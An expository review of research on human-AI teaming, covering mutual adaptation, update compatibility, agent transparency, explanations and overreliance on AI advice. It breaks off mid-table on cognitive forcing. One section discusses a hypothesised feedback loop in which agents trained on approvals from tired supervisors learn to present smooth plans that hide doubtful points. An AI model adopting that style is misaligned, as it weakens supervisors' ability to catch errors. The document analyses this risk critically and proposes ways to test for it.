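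This success is worrying if the operator is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In the table experiment, the robot's plan was always the better one, so a person who gave way was always right to do so. An operator should give way when the machine is right and refuse when it is wrong. The model's α doesn't measure whether people do this, because someone who was convinced and someone who gave up count as equally adaptable. If the robot had been wrong, giving way would have looked a lot like automation bias.

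Some participants also invented reasons for the robot's behaviour. One suggested that it "could not move backwards", which was not the reason. People who assume there is a good reason for a machine's strange behaviour will be slower to recognise a fault.

### Scouts that learn what their commander wants

In the table task, the robot knew which outcome was best and only had to learn about its partner. Often the person knows what matters instead. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with a game in which a person commands three robot scouts.

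The scouts had to cross an unknown map of 400 squares. On the way, they could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. Before the game, the commander learned how important each goal was, as percentages that added up to 100. The scouts didn't know these percentages, and the commander couldn't share them or steer the scouts directly. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and she accepted or rejected it.

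The scouts inferred her priorities from these answers using two assumptions. The first was that she was more likely to accept a route that suited her priorities. If she rejected a fast route that passed up resources, for example, resources probably mattered more to her than the scouts had estimated. The second was that she was trying to teach them. Three proposals allowed eight combinations of accept-or-reject answers, and the scouts assumed she had chosen the combination most likely to move their estimate toward her true priorities.

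The researchers divided 135 people into three equal groups. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the route was among the best for saving time. The third saw fuller explanations, which also covered what the scout was giving up and how it currently ranked the goals. These fuller explanations let people correct a scout's misunderstanding as well as its route. For example, a commander whose mission was to explore could see that a scout was wrongly sacrificing exploration to save time, and reject its proposal for that reason.

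Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts had learned by comparing the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between the last two wasn't significant. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the scouts put three out of four pairs of goals in the right order, and a τ of 0.2 means three out of five. Guessing would get half of them right.

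Each commander also had to estimate what the scouts currently thought her priorities were. People given full explanations did this best, and their accuracy levelled off halfway through the game. The accuracy of people given brief explanations levelled off three-quarters of the way through. People given no explanations were no better at the end than at the start, so watching the scouts had taught them very little about what the scouts were trying to do.

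The scouts' estimates settled down after a quarter of the game, and the researchers describe these results as convergence, but the estimates were still well short of the right answer. At a τ of 0.5, a scout could still have a quarter of the pairs of goals in the wrong order.

Full explanations also helped people understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but they didn't clearly help the scouts understand people. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting were too crude as responses for the detail to make a difference. If the responses were too crude, a supervisor who can only approve or reject will have the same difficulty, because she may understand exactly what is wrong but be unable to express it.

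Trust didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so the commanders had little reason to distrust them. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the commanders would have noticed a dangerous plan.

### Updates that undo what the user has learned

People also learn where a machine tends to go wrong, and they check it more carefully there. An update can make this knowledge out of date. Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a new version can be more accurate than the old one and still make the team perform worse, if it makes mistakes where the user has learned to rely on it.

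In an invented example from air traffic control, an AI assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them during storms. It gets 100 wrong, all during storms. The controller has noticed this, so she checks every recommendation it makes in a storm and accepts the rest. She catches 90 of the mistakes and misses 10.

Then the manufacturer updates the assistant, and it makes only 60 mistakes. Twenty are in storms, in cases it also got wrong before, but 40 are in clear weather. The controller keeps checking as she always has, and catches 18 of the mistakes in storms and none of the others. The team now misses 42 mistakes, more than four times as many as before, even though the assistant makes 40% fewer.

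Bansal and colleagues proposed a score for how compatible an update is with the user's experience:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old assistant was right 900 times, and the new one is right in 860 of those cases, so their compatibility is about 96%. This score counts every new mistake equally, but the 40 new mistakes are especially harmful because they all occur in cases the controller has stopped checking.

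The researchers found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates, and suggested penalising new mistakes more heavily during training, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The manufacturer could also tell the controller that clear-weather recommendations now need checking, but it would first have to know this, and she would have to change a habit that had worked well.

The controller in this example checks where experience has taught her to check, and is neither bored nor complacent in any ordinary sense. A machine that continually adapts to its user makes her job even harder, because its weaknesses may shift without an announced update.

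### Training with partners who change

An AI that will work with people who adapt needs to train with partners that adapt too. Training two AI agents together provides such partners, but the agents tend to develop habits that work only with each other. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players have to make the same dish without discussing which one. Agents trained together succeeded every time with their usual partner but only about 19% of the time with unfamiliar ones.

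NestRL trains agents in stages. It starts with simple partners that follow a fixed policy, then trains a set of followers to work out what a fixed partner is making and help with it. Finally, it freezes the followers and trains the main AI with them. The main AI meets partners that respond to what it does, but because the followers no longer learn, the two sides can't develop conventions that only they understand.

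The resulting AI succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it had not encountered before, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. Five other designs also did better after training in stages, and three of them scored higher than the researchers' own design. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the training method rather than a peculiarity of one system.

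Biswas and colleagues also tested the AI with 25 people, who each played two rounds of five games with it and two with PACE, an earlier system. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the new AI and 52.0% with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five games in a round with the new AI but stayed flat with PACE. They also felt less rushed with the new AI and rated it as more adaptive.

However, the AI had mostly learned to go first. With the simulated followers, it committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of games, and when it led, the follower went along with its choice 84% of the time. Mutual adaptation can therefore end with one partner leading and the other following. This is fine for making salad, where any of the three recipes would do, but it would be a poor arrangement for a supervisor who might need to overrule the machine.

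The AI behaved differently when its partners could make only some of the recipes. It picked up one ingredient and held it, and a partner who could make that dish fetched the matching ingredient sooner than one who couldn't. The AI used the response to decide whether to change recipe. An assistant might similarly probe its supervisor by making a small, harmless move that an attentive person would respond to. But people could learn to answer these probes without paying attention, as some Tesla drivers learned to answer reminders without continuing to watch the road.

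### What the experiments measured

Research on mutual adaptation has grown quickly, but it has mostly covered short periods. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. They say researchers often neglect adaptability and have rarely studied how teams improve over the long term. This is a serious gap for research on complacency, which may develop over months of good experience with a machine.

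Researchers study attention even less. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists the concepts and measures used in research on people and machines that learn from each other. In the first 19 studies in its table, trust appears eight times, cognitive load once, and attention and vigilance not at all.

Robots have adapted to many other things about people. *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) describes systems that respond to a person's goals, willingness to take risks and way of speaking. One robot measures the electrical activity of a person's muscles and takes over the physical work when the muscles tire. The system in the survey that comes closest to adapting to attention estimates whether a person is available and able to do a task.

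None of the experiments with people described above reports attention as a result. Nikolaidis and Shah measured waiting time, and Biswas and colleagues measured workload. The table experiment and the scouting game used attention checks to exclude participants who failed them, which is normal in online experiments because some participants click at random to get paid. Their results therefore can't show whether adaptation helps people who aren't paying attention.

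The tasks also made it hard to stop paying attention, because the table wouldn't move unless both partners pushed it the same way, and the dish needed an ingredient from each player. People may well stay attentive when a machine can't continue without them, but operators usually supervise machines that are meant to run without their help.

A better test would let a person and a machine adapt to each other for several weeks and then have the machine make a mistake. The person might know the machine well enough to notice immediately that it was behaving oddly, or she might have stopped monitoring it. Researchers could compare her with someone who had spent as long with a machine that never adapted.

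### Learning from tired approvals

A machine can also adapt to a person's inattention without an explicit model of her, if its developer trains it on her approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this could create a feedback loop in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement.

Developers commonly train the language models behind these agents on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by signals such as user approval. A tired supervisor might approve a plan because it sounds fluent, when an alert one might have read it carefully and rejected it. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next plan harder to examine properly, so the quality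 of approvals falls further. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the agent cannot detect that people are tired.

Some invented numbers show how few tired supervisors it might take. Suppose that an agent can present its plans frankly, with the doubtful points marked, or smoothly, with the doubts left out. Alert supervisors approve 80% of the frank plans and 70% of the smooth ones, because they find some of the hidden problems. Tired supervisors approve 60% of the frank plans, which raise questions they don't want to deal with, and 95% of the smooth ones. If a share t of the supervisors are tired, the approval rates are

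frank plans: 80 − 20t

smooth plans: 70 + 25t

in percent. The smooth plans win once t is above about 0.22. So even if more than three-quarters of the supervisors were alert and preferred frank plans, training on approvals alone could push the agent towards smooth ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose this feedback loop as a possibility in a position paper and don't test it experimentally. They support it with research on sycophancy, which found that people prefer, and place more trust in, models that validate them. This shows that people can reward outputs that don't serve them well, but not that fatigue makes the problem worse or that approvals from tired supervisors have changed how any agent behaves. Developers can also train on other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some now replace human feedback with feedback from AI systems, which should weaken this loop because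 fewer tired people would contribute to it.

The scouting game contains a small part of the mechanism. After each round, the commanders rated how satisfied they were with the scouts' proposals and explanations, and the system used these ratings to choose later explanations. This is sensible if people are satisfied by explanations that help them spot mistakes. But if they are tired and prefer explanations that are quick to read, the system would learn to provide those.

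Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its supervisor shows more signs of fatigue, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. They also suggest planting known errors in its output to see whether she catches them. To do this, a developer would need records of whether each output was correct, how long the supervisor spent on it and how long she had been working. Even then, a link between style and fatigue could have an innocent explanation, since she might save routine tasks for the end of the day or ask for shorter summaries when she is tired.

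A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on all approvals and another on an equal number of approvals from supervisors who had recently caught planted errors. Rested people would then review work from both agents that contained the same faults, without knowing which agent had produced it. If the hypothesis is right, they should miss more faults in the work of the agent trained on all approvals.

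## Systems that explain what they are doing to the person in charge

Even an honest explanation takes time to read. A supervisor can spend as long as she likes on it if the agent has finished its job and is waiting for approval, but while the task is still running, she has to stop watching something else to read it.

According to the National Academies, busy people generally can't absorb long explanations, so these usually have to wait for a quieter moment or a review afterwards. During the task, operators have to rely mainly on transparency, the continuing display of what the system is doing. Some researchers argue that operators need more transparency as AI systems learn and change, because what they know about a system will go out of date. But others think that operators in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate an AI system during the task, and should learn about it in briefings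 and debriefings.

### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed an influential model of what a live display should include. The model has three levels of information, one for each part of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and its proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcome, its likelihood of success and its uncertainty.

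Suppose an operator supervises several drones. One is flying up a valley to photograph a bridge and proposes a route over a ridge instead.

| Level | Question | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Destination: the bridge. A dashed line on the map marks the proposed route over the ridge |
| 2 | Why? | Fog reported in the valley. The other way round crosses a no-fly zone |
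| 3 | What will happen? | Arrival in 14 minutes instead of 11, with 20–30% of fuel left. The fog report is 40 minutes old, so the valley may have cleared |

With level 1 alone, the operator can see the drone's planned change of course. If another of her drones has just flown through the valley in clear air, she needs level 2 to realise that this one is relying on a bad report. Level 3 helps her decide whether to intervene, since a three-minute delay may not justify it.

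Chen and colleagues don't insist on all three levels, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Transparency is meant to help operators accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

They expected the extra reading to add to the operator's workload, and suggested reducing it with pictures. For example, a map could show vehicles that will arrive sooner as larger icons, and vehicles poorly equipped for the job as fainter ones. The operator could then see at a glance why the system hadn't sent the nearest vehicle.

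### Tests of the three levels

In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had students review an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles and choose which to carry out. According to the National Academies, adding reasons to the basic information increased correct use of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding level 3 increased correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%.

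The extra information probably made people better at telling good plans from bad ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms), since they accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both.

Studies differ on whether more information requires more time and effort from operators. Mercado's participants took no longer to decide when they had more information, and didn't report a higher workload. When Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, the fullest version again produced the best decisions, but people took longer to make them. The National Academies cite a 2019 study in which information about uncertainty helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload.

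More information doesn't always help, either. In an experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats in a simulated landscape while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. They understood and predicted the robot best when its display showed its actions, reasons and predictions. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further benefit. Information about uncertainty may matter more to someone who has to choose between plans, as Mercado's participants did, than to someone who only has to know what a robot is doing.

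### Two-way transparency

A machine can explain its actions perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. If an operator needs a photograph of a bridge within 12 minutes, a drone's clear explanation of its 14-minute route is little use unless the drone also has a way to get her deadline.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2014 model to cover this. In the new version, the person and the machine share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other. The machine also shows its assumptions about the person's tasks and about who is responsible for what, so that the person can correct them. Selkowitz's robot did a little of this by displaying its estimate of what the squad was doing.

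The operator also needs a way to change the machine's reasoning. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a planner that takes three constraints into account. The operator knows that one of them is irrelevant because she has intelligence reports that the planner doesn't have. She can tell the planner to ignore that constraint, but only if it has shown her that the constraint is in use. This is more precise than rejecting the whole plan and hoping the next one is better, which is roughly what the commanders in the scouting game had to do.

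In 2018 this extension was still a proposal. The three research programmes reviewed in the paper had mainly tested what machines show to people, and the paper leaves open how much teams would gain if people also gave information to machines. Typing instructions into a chat box takes up an operator's attention, and having to keep the machine informed about her aims, workload and plans would add to her work.

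### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether people become less complacent when an agent gives its reasons. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulator. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. Participants also had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer questions about the situation. Their commander sent messages saying whether each hazard was real or had cleared, so participants who kept up with the messages could tell when a detour was unnecessary.

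One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw both, along with how old the information behind the reason was (one hour, for example). The main measure of complacency was how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

In the first experiment, 60 people did the task with a map that showed hazards on their current route but nothing about the detour. Those who saw the reason for RoboLeader's suggestion behaved less complacently and chose better routes than those who saw only the suggestion, without reporting more workload. People who also saw how old the information was did about as badly as people who saw no reason at all. These two groups were worse at catching RoboLeader's mistakes than the group that saw only the reason, yet they reported more trust in it.

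Giving a reason probably helped because people could check it. A participant who read "dense fog" could compare it with the commander's latest message. The age of the report is much harder to use, because fog reported an hour ago may or may not still be there. A participant who also had camera feeds to watch might reasonably have given up on working that out and accepted the detour.

Wright and colleagues predicted that reasoning would help up to a point and then overload people, and the first experiment's results fit that prediction. But the extra information the third group got was ambiguous, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its ambiguity from the effect of its quantity. A line stating that the fog had lifted would also have given people more to read, but it would surely have helped. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues accept that clearer information might have had a different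 effect. This suggests adding a line to the drone display above on what the age of the fog report means, such as how long fog in that valley usually lasts.

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on complacency, possibly because people could now compare the routes for themselves. Showing people the age of the information still seemed to do harm, since those who saw it performed worse and decided faster.

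Results also depended on how inclined participants were to be complacent about automation, which a questionnaire measured before the task. High and low scorers were equally complacent when RoboLeader gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, low scorers did better, mainly because the reasons seemed to make high scorers worse. Perhaps people inclined to trust machines treat a reason as further evidence that the machine is right, without checking it. That would be a problem for employers, because explanations would harm the operators who most need help.

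These experiments are better evidence about judgement than about attention over a long watch. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants had plenty of reason to doubt it, and they had to respond at every decision. An operator watching a reliable system may have no such reason for doubt and no regular prompts to respond. The researchers also excluded three people who fell asleep during the first experiment, which is reasonable in a study of how people use reasons, but control rooms have to account for sleepy operators.

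### When the explanation gets in the way

Explanations can slow people down even when they increase understanding. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in the video game Minecraft. A person and an AI teammate had to make a house from 89 parts. The AI could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

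The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no explanation, although people could always see the game from the AI's point of view. The second gave a short phrase about what the AI had decided to do. The third showed a decision tree, a branching diagram of the rules the AI used to choose its actions, with the current path highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered questions about it. The explanations made no significant difference to how well people knew what was happening, presumably because they could already see it. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the AI's decisions, but only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

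In the second study, 30 other people actually built the house three times, once with each display. They thought they were playing with three different AIs, but only the display changed. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the AI's guesses about what they were doing as well as its own plans. This is a difficulty for two-way transparency, which requires the machine to show that kind of information.

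Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts learned too little from the explanation to justify the attention it took. The AI was designed to be helpful, and an experienced player could probably guess what it would do.

A simple calculation shows how the same explanation could help one person and hinder another. Suppose that it takes r seconds to read, changes what the person does with probability p, and saves her s seconds when it does. On average, it makes her faster only if

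p × s > r

Suppose that an explanation saves an operator 20 seconds when it changes what she does, and that a phrase takes 3 seconds to read and a decision tree takes 10. If explanations change what a novice does 40% of the time, each saves her an average of 8 seconds before reading time, so she gains 5 seconds from the phrase and loses 2 on the tree. If they change what an expert does only 5% of the time, each saves her an average of 1 second, so she loses 2 seconds on the phrase and 9 on the tree.

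Experts could have avoided this drawback by ignoring the panel. Either it caught their attention anyway, or they felt they should use it because the researchers had just given them a tutorial on it.

The result for experts and novices also needs repeating, because the researchers divided people into these groups after noticing two clusters in their building times, and each group was small. The two studies also used different people doing different things. The people whose awareness improved were only watching, so it isn't certain that the builders understood the AI any better.

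For a supervisor, the greater limitation is that the second study measured speed. If the explanation also revealed a serious fault once in 1,000 times, and missing the fault would delay the work by two hours, the average value of reading it would rise by 7.2 seconds, to 8.2 seconds for an expert. She should then read the phrase, though still not the tree. But she would read about 1,000 phrases for every fault she found, and nearly all of them would waste her time. The explanations would be one more thing to monitor for a rare signal, and she might well stop reading them before the one that matters, just as operators stop checking a machine that has always worked.

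People's opinions are an unreliable guide to whether an explanation helps more than it hinders. Participants rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the tree gave novices no clear benefit and explanations slowed experts down. A company that chose its display by asking users which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

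### Fitting the explanation to the person

If novices need explanations that slow experts down, a system could adapt its explanations to each person. Its designer has to decide when the system should explain, how much it should include, and what form it should use.

A system can explain continuously, at each step or on request. Explaining on request suits an expert, who can skip what she already knows, but an operator who has stopped paying attention won't ask. The system might give anything from a bare suggestion to a full account of the reasons and alternatives. It could use text, speech or a picture, and speech lets the operator keep her eyes on the task.

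These choices are easiest to make by role and experience, which don't change from minute to minute. Paleja's results would favour giving a newcomer a short phrase and an expert less, at least if speed matters most. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest also considering how much the operator knows about her surroundings, because reasons helped most in the convoy experiment where people knew least.

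*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explainable AI (XAI) system that adjusts its explanations from moment to moment. The system would use brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate an operator's workload, stress and emotions. From these it would estimate how much the operator trusts the AI, then change the timing, detail, content and form of its explanations. An operator with a high workload would get short summaries, and one under stress would get calming explanations early. If an operator seemed disengaged, the system would switch to visual or interactive formats to regain their attention.

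This is a conceptual framework, with no experiment to show that it works. It would depend on the same kind of sensors as adaptive automation, which detect some mental states much better than others. A more basic problem is that it aims to build and maintain trust. One of its rules is to offer corrective or reassuring explanations when the AI performs badly, to recover the person's trust. A correction is useful, but reassurance is close to the opposite of what a supervisor needs at that point, because she should trust the machine less, as Chen and colleagues argued in 2014.

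A small experiment shows how trust can rise without better results. Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, had 30 people work with a robot in a simulated rescue for eight minutes. When the robot found a victim, it suggested what to do. For half of the participants, the amount of explanation depended on an estimate of their workload, which the robot calculated without any sensors on the body:

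workload = 0.1 × time occupied + 0.4 × task switching + 0.25 × severity of current task + 0.25 × time pressure

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone has been busy for half of the last minute (0.5) and has a task-switching score of 0.4. She is carrying a victim, which counts as the most severe kind of task (1), and time pressure is 0.6. Her workload is 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.61.

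Up to 0.25, the robot normally gave its confidence, its reason and what would happen if the person chose otherwise. Between 0.25 and 0.5 it left out the alternative, and between 0.5 and 0.75 it also left out the reason. Above 0.75 it gave only the suggestion. The person in the example would therefore learn the robot's confidence but not its reason.

People who got the adjusted explanations trusted the robot more (3.77 versus 3.46 on a five-point scale) and ignored fewer of its suggestions (16% versus 29%). But they didn't rescue more victims or work more smoothly with the robot. Their average score was 24.2 points out of 36, compared with 25.0 for the other group. Their average workload rating was also slightly higher, at 54 versus 49 out of 100, though with 15 people in each group this could easily be chance.

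The other group's robot chose its combinations of explanations at random, so the difference in trust might have arisen because random explanations seem odd, rather than because explanations that match a person's workload are especially good. People also accepted more suggestions without scoring any better, so the extra acceptances apparently helped the team little.

Lei's rule makes sense in a short emergency but would suit a long watch less well. Time pressure in the formula rises during the session, so explanations tend to get shorter towards the end, when a supervisor may be least inclined to look for reasons herself. The rule also gives the fullest explanations to people with the least to do. That is sensible if they have time to read, but an operator may have little to do because she has stopped paying attention, and a longer explanation is unlikely to regain it.

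Fernando and colleagues' rule for disengaged people at least addresses this case. To test it, researchers would have to wait until people's attention lapsed, change the form of the explanation, and see whether they then caught a rare fault. None of the experiments above did this. Lei's task lasted eight minutes, Paleja and colleagues measured how fast people built a house, and RoboLeader made mistakes too often for anyone to get used to it being right.

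## Explanations of AI advice and whether people check them

Many AI systems only give advice, perhaps with a reason, and a person decides what to do. Nothing else is running while she reads, so she has more time for an explanation than someone supervising a convoy. The hope is that bad advice will usually come with a bad reason, and that she will notice it.

By 2020, many experiments seemed to support this, because people who got AI advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI got 87% right by itself.

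Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task.

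Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw both of these and an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For law questions, it was a short written argument, which the researchers prepared themselves because no automated method produced reasonable ones. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

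The AI's help improved people's accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw its answer and confidence got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people who also saw the highlighted words got 88% right.

This average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a rise of 2 percentage points in people's accuracy on those would offset a fall of about 10 points on the other 8. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice that people had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

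Book reviews were an exception, since explanations of the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants saw the right answer after each review, so they may have learned to discount its advice. A supervisor who seldom finds out whether the advice was right can't learn this way.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so someone who rejected its answers out of general suspicion would usually have been wrong.

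Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer. The term covers both automation bias and rubber-stamping.

### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. On this account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because many take about as much effort to check as doing the task unaided. Moray and Inagaki had reasoned similarly about how often to look at a reliable machine.

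A simple version of the idea is

value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided

Suppose an AI's advice is wrong 5% of the time, each uncaught error wastes 40 minutes of the user's time, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes, so the user should skip a check that takes 3 minutes but do one that takes 1 minute. An explanation that shortens the check from 3 minutes to 1 would therefore change what the user does, but one that takes 3 minutes to work through would not, however accurate it was.

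If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth about 19 seconds, and she should skip both. So as an AI gets better, its explanations have to become quicker to check to keep people checking.

An explanation can also make errors harder to find. If a persuasive but wrong reason cuts the chance of finding an error from 80% to 40%, a check at the original error rate is worth only 0.8 minutes, less than the 1 minute it takes. A person who checks anyway will miss more errors.

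Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory by giving 731 people mazes to solve. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which the person could reach. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes, which are much harder to solve but still fairly easy to check. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

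The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). People overrelied on the AI more than with the path, and about as much as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each maze they solved correctly. In the last experiment, they could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for a path in a medium-difficulty maze than in an easy one, and more for a path than for written directions.

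The result for hard mazes has another possible explanation. Without a highlighted path, some people may have tried to solve the maze, got lost and accepted the AI's answer. That would count as overreliance even though they hadn't decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. The bonus result is better evidence that people choose how much to check, because a larger reward doesn't make a maze easier.

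The experiments are less informative about supervising a system that almost never fails, because the researchers kept the AI's accuracy at about 80% throughout. They also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path, whereas few real explanations reveal errors so reliably.

### Answers that are easy to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. For example, a maze is hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed path by following it and looking for walls. Similarly, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can verify the answer.

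Highlighted words in a film review look similar but are much less help in checking the AI's answer. Fok and Weld describe a review that praises the special effects, then complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. An AI might highlight the praise and classify the review as positive. The highlights show why the AI chose that answer, but the person still has to read the whole review to find out whether it is right, and she could have done that without the AI.

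Fok and Weld argue that whether an explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer matters much less than whether it helps a person check that answer. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the AI guessed the exit and worked out the path afterwards. A truthful account of thousands of numerical weights does not help someone with one decision to make, though it may help an engineer looking for faults in the system.

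They tested the claim against 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether people and an AI together had done better than either alone. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the team did better. It did better in only three of the other 24 cases, including two from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three it also did better without explanations.

Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so they could have classified them in a way that suited the theory. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results. Still, the distinction accounts for the maze results, and an explanation that nobody could check seems unlikely to help people find errors.

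An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. For example, suppose a person gets 80% of questions right alone, and the AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself with her usual 80% accuracy. Together they get 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% right.

In many tasks, people can't use an explanation to verify the AI's advice. Nothing in a defendant's file can establish whether he will commit another crime, so no explanation can verify a prediction about it. In other tasks, an explanation can only expose mistakes. If the AI's path to an exit goes through a wall, its reasoning is wrong, but the operator still doesn't know which exit is right. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a highlighted route to one of them doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld suspect that people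 would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, an operator can't judge whether a planner's recommended route for a drone is the "best" one without seeing the alternatives.

Fok and Weld also object to how researchers measure overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for her to accept its answer when she is unsure. Under the usual definition, her decision is still overreliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. They would rather judge the decision by whether she had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. Moray and Inagaki raised much the same objection to how complacency is measured.

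### Making people think before they accept

If people don't check because checking takes effort, a designer can make the explanation easier to check or make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The second approach is called cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

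Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a note on how confident it was. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

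- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person gave an answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change her mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

| Design | Right, all questions | Right, when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
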